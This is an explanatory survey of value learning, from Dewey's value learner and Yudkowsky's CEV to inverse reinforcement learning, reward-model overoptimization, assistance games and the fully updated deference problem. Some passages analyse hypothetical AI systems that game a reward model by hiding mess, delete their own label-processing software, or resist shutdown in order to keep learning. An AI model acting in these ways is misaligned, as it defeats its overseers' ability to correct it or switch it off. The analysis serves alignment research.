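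Dewey's agent can learn a utility function that nobody has specified in advance, but only if its designers tell it what counts as evidence, a condition Dewey acknowledged. In the example, the designers supplied the 0.8 and the 0.2. If they had assumed that parents move vases equally often under either function, the probability would stay at 0.3 and the robot would keep taking the fast route, however often it saw a parent put the vase on the shelf.

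Dewey removed the separate learning stage, but his agent still maximizes an explicit objective. The inner sum, Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h), gives every complete history a single number, and the designers fix that number for all histories when they write the pool and the evidence rule. Mathematically, the agent therefore maximizes one fixed utility function over histories, although *Value learners & wireheading*, an online post about Dewey's paper, describes it as having a mutable value system. AIXI maximizes reward in much the same way, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) has since extended AIXI to a wider class of utility functions over histories.

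### Goals as hypotheses in 2001

The idea of an AI that is uncertain about its own goals dates from 2001 or earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that an AI should treat its top-level goals as hypotheses about "Friendliness", his term for what it ought to aim at, and that its programmers should correct those goals while it works. LessWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning* credits Dewey with suggesting value learning in 2011.

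An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop its programmers from deleting one. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose goals are only its best guesses has no reason to block the deletion, because the deletion is useful information.

Yudkowsky worked through an example in which the AI assigns a 90% probability to X being Friendly. It estimates that its programmers will approve 80% of the time if X is Friendly and object 90% of the time if it isn't. It also allows for a few mistakes. If they approve, the probability that X is Friendly rises to 99.86%. If they object, the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. If they say nothing, the probability that X is Friendly rises to about 95%, because the programmers comment more reliably on bad things than on good ones.

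This makes *Creating Friendly AI* an early exception to the two-stage picture. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a data-mining tool serves its users while the programmers type comments such as "You have not been Friendly", so the system learns and acts at the same time. The programmers still write its first goals. They also tell it that they know what Friendliness means, and it must believe this before it can treat their comments as evidence. Yudkowsky warned that uncertainty alone was not enough. If certain events merely push a goal's "probability" up or down, that number may measure only the goal's strength, and the AI may pursue those events instead of Friendliness.

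### The handover in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) looks more like a two-stage proposal. Under the proposal, usually shortened to CEV, a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions, or "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and act where people's wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a better-informed Fred would ask for box B.

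In the dialogue with Hibbard, Muehlhauser described how CEV might work in two stages. A first AI would learn and extrapolate our values, then use them to build a utility function for a superintelligent successor. The wiki entry *Coherent extrapolated volition* likewise describes a procedure that generates the AI's utility function.

The 2004 text fits the two-stage picture less neatly. Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation procedure an "initial dynamic" and allows it to rewrite or replace itself. It is meant to find out what humanity would want to run instead. That could be another AI, a legislative procedure or a constitution, so the result need not be a utility function. Learning can also continue after the system starts to act, since it keeps looking for outcomes that people would later regret and changes its rules when it finds them. Yudkowsky took goal preservation as a reason to design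 a utility function that people could correct, and that would stay correctable as the system modified itself, rather than as a reason to finish the objective in advance.

CEV does include a handover, in which the programmers give up control. Before that point, they can spend years adjusting the procedure. If the young AI finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down rather than guessing. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers may switch the system off but not steer it, because Yudkowsky regarded steering as a way of taking over the world. Eventually they set the AI "irrevocably in motion" and have no further special role.

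The programmers have to define what it means to know more or think faster, and decide how to weigh strong wishes against muddled ones. They also choose whose wishes count at the start. Yudkowsky would begin with everyone alive and let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees. He preferred a collective procedure to granting each person their own wish, because people could use the collective procedure to switch to individual wishes but not the reverse. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later described CEV as something to attempt only when extremely confident that one can align an AI with complicated targets.

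### Bostrom and Soares on learning while acting

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed Dewey's approach. Bostrom imagines a set of values sealed in an envelope and an AI whose goal is to realize whatever values the envelope contains. The AI can act on its best guess about the contents and improve the guess as it learns more. The designers don't need to know the right values, but they need a criterion that picks them out. One criterion Bostrom discusses is what a particular simulated person would report after thinking the matter through.

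Soares starts with a system that has a world model, a way of rating outcomes, and a rule that picks the action with the best-rated outcome. People provide labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, and each new label changes the ratings while the system runs. Unlike Dewey's agent, this one acts on its current ratings as though they were final. Suppose the tidying robot currently gives 10 to a tidy room with a broken vase, and foresees that next week's labels will lower this to −40. After that change it would take the slow route, which scores only 8 per run on its current ratings. By those ratings, it would gain 2 points on every run by deleting the software that processes labels. Soares said nobody had a complete proposal for preventing this.

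Soares also considered a "do what I mean" design, in which the designers mark part of the world model as the operator and write explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences. He thought IRL could be seen as an approach of this kind. The rules would have to keep working as the system's understanding of the world improved. He illustrated the difficulty with the example of a system built to make diamond, whose designers write a tool that finds carbon atoms in its world model. If the system learns nuclear physics and adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may no longer find any carbon, which would leave the system almost indifferent between outcomes. A rule for finding the operator could fail in the same way when the system switches from modelling a person as a simple reward function to modelling them as cells and atoms.

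The operators stay involved because no set of labels covers everything that matters. Soares wanted the system to notice what the labels leave unclear and ask about it. But it might ask about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and not ask whether happy-looking figures need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest.

A separate learning stage is therefore the least common part of the two-stage picture in these proposals, while nearly all of them keep a maximizer. The designers still hand-write the instructions for finding out what people value, though they no longer list the values themselves.

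| Proposal | When learning stops | Who acts meanwhile | What designers write | Can the objective change later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) | No set end | The AI, with corrections from programmers | The first goals, and the belief that programmers know what is Friendly | Yes, through programmers' corrections |
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | No set end | The AI, which stops or asks for help when unsure | The first extrapolation procedure, and whose wishes count | Yes, through extrapolated wishes, but not by programmers after launch |
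| Dewey (2011) | Never | The learner | The pool of functions, starting probabilities and evidence rule | The probabilities change, but the rule doesn't |
| Hibbard (2012) | At a time designers choose, perhaps with later relearning | Surrogate agents | The list of people, and the method for getting and combining ratings | An open question in 2012, and yes according to Hibbard in 2019 |
| Bostrom (2014) | Never | The learner | The criterion that picks out the right values | Beliefs about it change, but the criterion doesn't |
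| Soares (2015) | No set end, though the system may delete its learner | The learner, with labels and answers from operators | The labels, and rules for reading preferences | Yes, unless the system prevents it |

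## Errors in an inferred objective and what strong optimization does with them

Inferring people's values and maximizing the result can both go wrong. If the tidying robot misjudges the family's values, its estimate û differs from their real utility function u. Its planner then searches for the option û rates highest, which may be one that û greatly overrates.

### What IRL assumes about people

To infer values from behaviour, IRL needs an assumption about how people get from values to behaviour. The first algorithms looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. As Mindermann and Armstrong explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), most researchers later moved to an assumption called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. It allows for mistakes, but makes better actions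 exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′)).

Here Q(a) is how good action a is for the person, the sum is over all available actions a′, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and a person with a very large β almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose that before vacuuming, a parent can either lift the vase onto a shelf, which loses 1 point for the effort, or leave it where it is, with a one in ten chance of breaking it. In the family's numbers, breaking the vase loses 50 points, because it turns a 10 into a −40. Leaving the vase therefore loses 5 points on average, so lifting it is better by 4. With β = 0.5, the formula predicts that the parent will lift the vase 88% of the time. A robot that sees this behaviour and assumes β = 0.5 correctly infers that breaking the vase loses 50 points. If it assumes β =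 1, it infers that lifting is better by only 2 points, so breaking the vase loses only 30.

The second estimate is wrong, but the robot still takes the slow route. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose the parent cares about the vase as much as before but often forgets it, lifting it only half the time. Under noisy rationality, an even split means the two actions are equally good, so the robot infers a penalty of 10 for a broken vase. It now gives 0 to a tidy room with a broken vase. The fast route scores 9 and the slow route scores 8, so the robot takes the fast one.

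Assuming that people never make mistakes would be worse still. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that IRL based on perfect rationality has no robustness to errors in its model of people, whereas IRL based on Boltzmann rationality is robust to many kinds of error.

Some ambiguity remains even with a correct model of the person. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so ambiguity about scale is harmless. But behaviour in one house may also fit several reward functions that imply different best behaviour in another house. The 2000 paper that introduced IRL already acknowledged this kind of problem, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. If the person behaves optimally, watching them in enough different environments solves it.

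### One behaviour, three explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong identified an ambiguity that more observation cannot remove. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, where p is everything that turns R into behaviour, including reasoning, habits and biases. The person's policy is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to infer both R and p from it.

Suppose the father always lifts the vase before vacuuming. At least three explanations fit.

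- He is rational and wants the vase to survive. His reward function is R.
- He is anti-rational and wants the vase to break. His reward function is −R, and he always picks the action that serves it worst.
- He has no preferences at all. His reward function is zero everywhere, and he lifts the vase out of fixed habit.

A robot that accepted the first explanation would protect the vase, one that accepted the second would smash it for him, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do anything. In fact, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because we can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that behaviour. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and others, Mindermann and Armstrong show that an AI without assumptions about the planner can't limit its losses much either. Whatever it does, some reward function consistent with all the evidence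 makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, but this does not rule out the strange explanations here. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying a planner to a reward function to get the policy takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can also turn the policy into the explanation in which the father has no preferences, by adding a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy. That explanation is therefore about as simple as any that fits.

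The same argument applies to an account in which a father's only goal is to do whatever he does. He never makes a mistake in that account, so a robot has no basis for improving on his behaviour. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, since a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible explanation could have the shortest code. Mindermann and Armstrong conjectured, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, and they supported this with evidence from psychology. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include thousands of such details.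 People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so an account of somebody's mistakes contains judgments that their behaviour doesn't settle. I find the evidence persuasive, but the problem with opposites does not depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

More data would not help, because the observer in the proof already knows what the father would do in every situation, and all three explanations predict the same behaviour. The observer also needs an assumption about how the father's behaviour relates to his values. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't by themselves establish what ought to be.

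### Which actions count as mistakes

Christiano had reached a similar view through his thought experiment about a complete table of human behaviour, which he called the "easy goal inference problem". A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included, even though more accurate models are normally better in machine learning. To do better than the person, the machine has to decide which actions were mistakes and leave them out. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair" in IRL, and he expected it to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Simple error models had worked in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

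One reply is that reasonable assumptions about error may be enough. People work out what others want all the time and often agree, even though the impossibility result applies to them too. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and hoped researchers could find a small set of them to build into machines.

The forgetful parent shows how such an assumption could help. Suppose the robot knows that the parent forgets the vase 45% of the time. Out of 100 occasions, the parent then remembers the vase on 55 and lifts it on 50 of those, or 91%. With β = 1, the robot infers a penalty of about 33 points for a broken vase. That is still below the true penalty of 50, but it is enough to make the robot take the slow route. However, the robot can't infer the 45% from the parent's behaviour with the vase, which looks the same whether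 they forget it or don't care about it.

*Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a later post in Shah's series, lists several possible sources. Researchers could specify a known bias exactly, or learn the biases and the values together while assuming that people are not too far from rational. They could also assume that people's stated values should mostly match their actions, or that regret signals a mistake. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planners who think only a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. Their system can infer a goal even from a plan that fails.

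All of these methods accept some risk that the assumption is wrong. Using several reward functions doesn't remove that risk, because an agent like Dewey's still maximizes a single weighted average of them. The impossibility result rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but leaves open whether an approximate model of human error would be good enough. That depends partly on how maximization affects the remaining errors.

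### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect interpretation of people's behaviour would cover only the situations they have faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, who surely does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin or seen the cousin react to a scorpion, but infers this preference from other things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

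De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should make the same kind of inference. People value many things because they lead to other things, so a machine that knows some of a person's values and beliefs can calculate others. In the proposal, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x. Suppose Miriam values avoiding flu at 100 points and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 6 points to her, even if she has never had one and gets no pleasure from the injection. The tidying robot could use the same reasoning to infer that the family would not want it to store toys on a hot stove, even though nobody has ever tried it.

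An ordinary utility function can represent that Miriam values the vaccine, but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning may therefore infer from her visit to the clinic that vaccination is rewarding in itself. A machine that maximized this reward would have an incentive to vaccinate her repeatedly.

The proposal lets a machine infer more from a limited set of observations, but it doesn't solve the problem of the three fathers. It assumes that people's values fit together rationally, which is another normative assumption, and a mistake about a basic value would spread to every value calculated from it. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

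### When the objective leaves something out

Suppose the inferred objective û is right about everything it covers but leaves some things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied when maximizing such a proxy makes people worse off than they were at the start.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever. The robot receives a proxy for that utility that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

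Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and raises revenue and engagement together.

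| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy and true utility rise together at first, but the last 0.14-point gain in the proxy comes with a loss of nearly 2 points of true utility. The outcome doesn't depend on which two attributes the designers chose, because maximizing the sum of any two would end at 14.14.

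Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version. Under two main conditions, maximizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, including its starting level. The first condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this, since each extra unit of an attribute then brings less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

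The second condition limits how widely the theorem applies. A vase can break only once, so the family loses at most 50 points if the objective leaves the vase out. The theorem is more worrying for things that can keep getting worse, such as public trust or the climate.

### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a person who checks the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the robot off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because the robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. They therefore assumed an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps raise the proxy.

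The person should then choose the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, a small increase in revenue or engagement is at first worth seven times as much as the same increase in diversity or well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right proxy to begin with, even though maximizing them forever does harm. The person should stop the robot when each attribute reaches 5, because all four are then equally valuable at the margin. Every step before that point is an improvement, as long as the robot moves slowly enough between checks.

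This is a strong argument against fixing the proxy in advance, but it assumes that the person knows at each check which attributes matter most, including those they can't put into the proxy, and that the robot doesn't interfere with the checks.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extended the worry to objectives that score outcomes, whether written by people or learned from data. They asked how much information about people's real preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their lower bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must identify. That number is large because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing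 one outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

The basic version of this theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and de Font-Reaulx's scorpion example is a good reason to doubt that. Marklund and colleagues prove another version in which values carry over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and they argue that the requirement could remain just as large. Whether their conclusion holds for real systems depends mainly on how far human values generalize. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about people's preferences can be useful if the optimization is weak enough.

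### Why a low error rate is not enough

An objective can also be wrong about a few things rather than leave them out. Suppose a robot generates tidying plans at random. Nearly all of them have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a reward model scores these perfectly. One plan in 1,000 sweeps everything, including the vase, behind the sofa. The camera shows a clear floor, so the reward model scores this plan 20, while the family would score it −10. The robot considers some number of plans and carries out the one the reward model scores highest.

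| Plans considered | Chance of hiding the mess | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.6 |
| 5,000 | 99% | −9.9 |

Given random pairs of plans, this reward model would pick the better one at least 99.8% of the time, but the robot does worse than chance once it considers 1,000 plans. Low error on typical data therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy after optimization, because the optimizer chooses atypical plans. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that a reward model's accuracy may not be enough to show how badly a policy will overoptimize it.

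A reward model's high accuracy does not guarantee fast learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proved that true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Accuracy measures whether better answers get higher scores, but if the scores are almost equal, reinforcement learning gets only a weak signal. A robot that picks the best of many plans doesn't have this problem, since it needs only the ranking.

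### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and falls in language models. Human judges would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimized GPT-3-series language models against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

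For reinforcement learning, the results fitted the formula

true reward = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. The constant a reflects how quickly true reward rises, and b reflects how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and the natural logarithm, true reward peaks at about 1.36 when d is near 2.7. It returns to zero when d is near 7.4, so the policy is then no better than before training, and further training makes it worse. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising, so it gives no warning.

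Gao and colleagues explained the curve with two forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one form, the score is the true reward plus random noise, so optimization partly selects for lucky noise. Under simple assumptions, this slows the rise in true reward but can't reverse it. They attributed most of the fall to the other form, in which the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

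Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true reward fell more slowly. Larger policies gained less from training but did not overoptimize more. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also warned that the curve might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

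### What later work changed

The 2022 curve describes one round of training against a frozen reward model. Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if developers collected new comparisons and trained a new reward model several times during training. They assumed that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, each round repeats the early, useful part of the curve, and four rounds would give a peak four times as high.

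Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and found a smaller benefit. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains began to level off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The best method pooled all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original state each round. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the prediction assumed, worked badly. Once such a policy had overoptimized, better reward models often failed to correct it. The results fit Lambert's description of overoptimization as "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, but they also show that new feedback can greatly reduce it.

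Overoptimization can follow the same curve even without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits their results well when GPT-4's judgments are used to measure quality.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

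√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The reason is that optimization resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, and the best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Comparisons provide information only about the answers they include, so they limit how many draws the policy can usefully choose from.

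They tested how the formula depends on the amount of data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. For their smallest reward model, the results could not distinguish the formula from growth in proportion to log M, but both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people. If the formula holds more widely, adding data would help only slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the best achievable gain would mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

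### How the two steps compound

Inference errors and optimization make each other worse. The forgetful parent led the robot to treat a broken vase as no worse than an untidy room. More observations of the same parent would only make it more confident in that estimate, and a better planner would find more ways to save time by risking the vase. Neither improvement would reveal the mistake, because the robot would still predict the parent's behaviour well and score highly on its own objective.

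The errors are also likely to be largest for the plans a strong optimizer chooses, because it looks for plans that nobody has tried, while people's behaviour provides evidence about the situations they normally meet. The robot would hardly need a reward function if it only copied the parents. It needs one in order to do better than they do, but then it must use the model of human error to decide which of their habits to drop. Their behaviour can't confirm that the model is right.

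The experiments on overoptimization leave out part of this problem. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold scores count as the truth by definition, so the curve measures only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. With real people there is a second gap, between the labels and what people want. A reward model could match every label and still carry the labellers' mistakes into the maximization step, and even the gold score would not show the resulting damage.

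## Agents that go on learning the objective while they act

A robot that has finished learning can't correct its mistakes about what people value. If it has inferred that the family care little about the vase, their shouts when it knocks the vase over can't change its objective. The obvious remedy is to let it keep learning while it works. The best-known formal version is the assistance game, which *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes as a response to problems with the naive plan.

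### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two faults in using IRL to align a robot with a person. First, a robot shouldn't adopt the person's reward function as its own. If people's behaviour shows that they want coffee in the morning, the robot should help them get it, not want coffee itself. Second, IRL assumes that people act efficiently, as if no robot were there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would instead explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and let it try, because the robot would learn much less from watching them quickly make one cup.

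In their model, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) or an assistance game, the two players, a human and a robot, share one reward function. This function contains an unknown quantity θ that stands for what the human wants. For the tidying robot, θ might include how much the family care about the vase.

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ, using probabilities that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't.
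2. Both players see the current state s, and each chooses an action.
3. The actions earn a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which counts equally for both players.
4. Each player sees what the other did, the world moves to a new state, and the game returns to step 2.

The robot and the human both do better if the robot knows θ. This gives the robot a reason to watch the human and ask questions, and the human a reason to teach, without anyone having to add learning or teaching as separate goals.

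IRL produces an estimate of a reward function, whereas solving an assistance game produces a pair of policies, one for each player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each possible θ. The robot never has to settle on one value of θ, and its belief can change at every step.

The two-stage picture is the special case of this game in which the human is present for a learning phase and then leaves the robot to act alone. The robot will get no more evidence after that phase, so its best policy is to maximize reward for the average θ under its belief. If the human acted as an ordinary expert in the learning phase, the robot's best response is to run IRL and then maximize the reward it has learned.

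Even in this case, acting as an ordinary expert is not always the human's best choice. In an example from the paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more than paperclips.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
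|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then learn only that θ is below a half, and would make far too many staples. By giving up 0.02, the human shows the robot that the two items are worth about the same and gains about 4 overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot earned more reward afterwards when the person chose demonstrations to teach it than when the person just collected the most reward. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way, even if the robot's software is built on the assumption that they don't.

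### One policy or two modules

In the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and others compared assistance with two-stage designs. A reward-learning system learns the objective in one module and chooses actions in another, although the first module can pass on a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. An assistance system uses a single policy both to learn the objective and to act.

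In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice will be home in an hour. A reward-learning robot can guess the filling now, and will be right one time in three, or it can wait for her answer before starting, which delays the pie by an hour. An assistance robot can plan around an answer it doesn't have yet, so it makes the crust, which is the same for all three pies, asks Alice when she comes in, and adds the right filling.

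Alternating between the two modules doesn't solve this. Shah and the other researchers considered a system that does, say, ten steps of reward learning, then ten of control, and repeats. The control module still plans as though no further answers were coming, so it has no reason to leave the pie unfilled until Alice gets home.

A robot that uses a single policy for learning and acting can also choose better questions. A robot whose only task is to learn the reward function might ask when its owner likes to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide in an alien invasion, since all three answers are relevant to the reward function. An assistance robot knows what it is likely to do next, so it can postpone questions that don't yet affect its actions. It can also learn from what someone is doing at that moment. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie,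 it can fetch the mixing bowl without first watching her bake a whole pie.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) add in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when people know least about what information would help the machine.

Shah distinguished how people train a system from how the trained system behaves. Training with human feedback could produce a system that behaves like two modules, or one that behaves like an assistant. The 2020 comparison is about the trained system's behavior, so it doesn't show that a training method with separate steps must produce a system that reasons in separate steps.

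### What deferring is worth

Asking is most valuable before an action that the robot can't undo. Suppose the tidying robot finds a stack of old drawings on the floor and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that they are rubbish. Throwing them away is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the family wants to keep them. Leaving them is worth 0. If it asks, the family will let it throw them away only if they are rubbish.

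| Probability that they are rubbish | Throw away | Leave | Let the family decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At 0.6, asking is worth 6 points more than the best choice the robot can make alone. The robot defers because it wants what the family want, and they know more than it does about what that is. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the general result that uncertainty about utility gives a machine an incentive to get supervision. The same reasoning applies to an off switch, because a parent reaching for it is evidence that the robot is doing something wrong.

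The advantage of asking over acting is 20 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the drawings are rubbish, so it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. When p is 0.99, the advantage is 0.2, and the robot wouldn't ask if it would lose more than that through the delay.

The table's figures also hold only if the family never make mistakes. Suppose they give the wrong answer one time in ten. At a confidence of 0.6, asking is still worth 4.6, which is much better than acting. At 0.99, asking is worth 8.89 and acting is worth 9.7, so the robot should act without asking unless the family are wrong less than about 2% of the time.

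*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The first reason can apply to a robot that judges every option by its worst possible result. Leaving the drawings scores 0, and so does asking, because the family might say no. If asking lowers the score even slightly, this robot will never ask. Whether a robot defers therefore depends on how it makes decisions and what it believes about people, as well as on its uncertainty.

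### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection starts from the last row of the table. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that gives equal probability to three possible utility functions and begins to pursue the first. When its programmers walk towards the off switch, it concludes that the first function is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

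Suppose the AI could score 100 on the right function if it knew which of the two that was, but can score only 50 with a compromise between them. If it shut down, people would pursue what they want less efficiently than the AI could but would still reach 60, so shutting down beats the compromise. But the AI can do better still by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which function is right, and then scoring 100. It can see this before it has learned anything, so the prospect of learning later gives it a reason to resist shutdown now.

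This would do little harm if the AI were sure to end up with the right function, but the rules it uses to interpret evidence may lead it to the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so people hope it will defer to them. Once they tell it the colour is red, it has no further use for them, because it was never uncertain about the mistaken part of its goal, which was making paperclips.

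Designers might try to keep the AI uncertain about its objective by making it believe that it can't learn the objective from people. Arbital argues that this would also remove the AI's reason to defer to them. The AI defers because it expects people to act on the right objective, and if it expects that, it can learn the objective from their actions.

Russell, replying to Astral Codex Ten, maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off, and said that the argument assumes an AI that starts with weak beliefs about human preferences and converges gradually. *Updated Deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* also defends the approach, while allowing that the approach may have other problems that nobody can solve. According to a comment on that post, the two sides disagree because many researchers doubt that anyone can write a procedure that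 will learn the right values even from unlimited data. These researchers want an AI that accepts correction even if that problem remains unsolved, and uncertainty about utility doesn't give them one.

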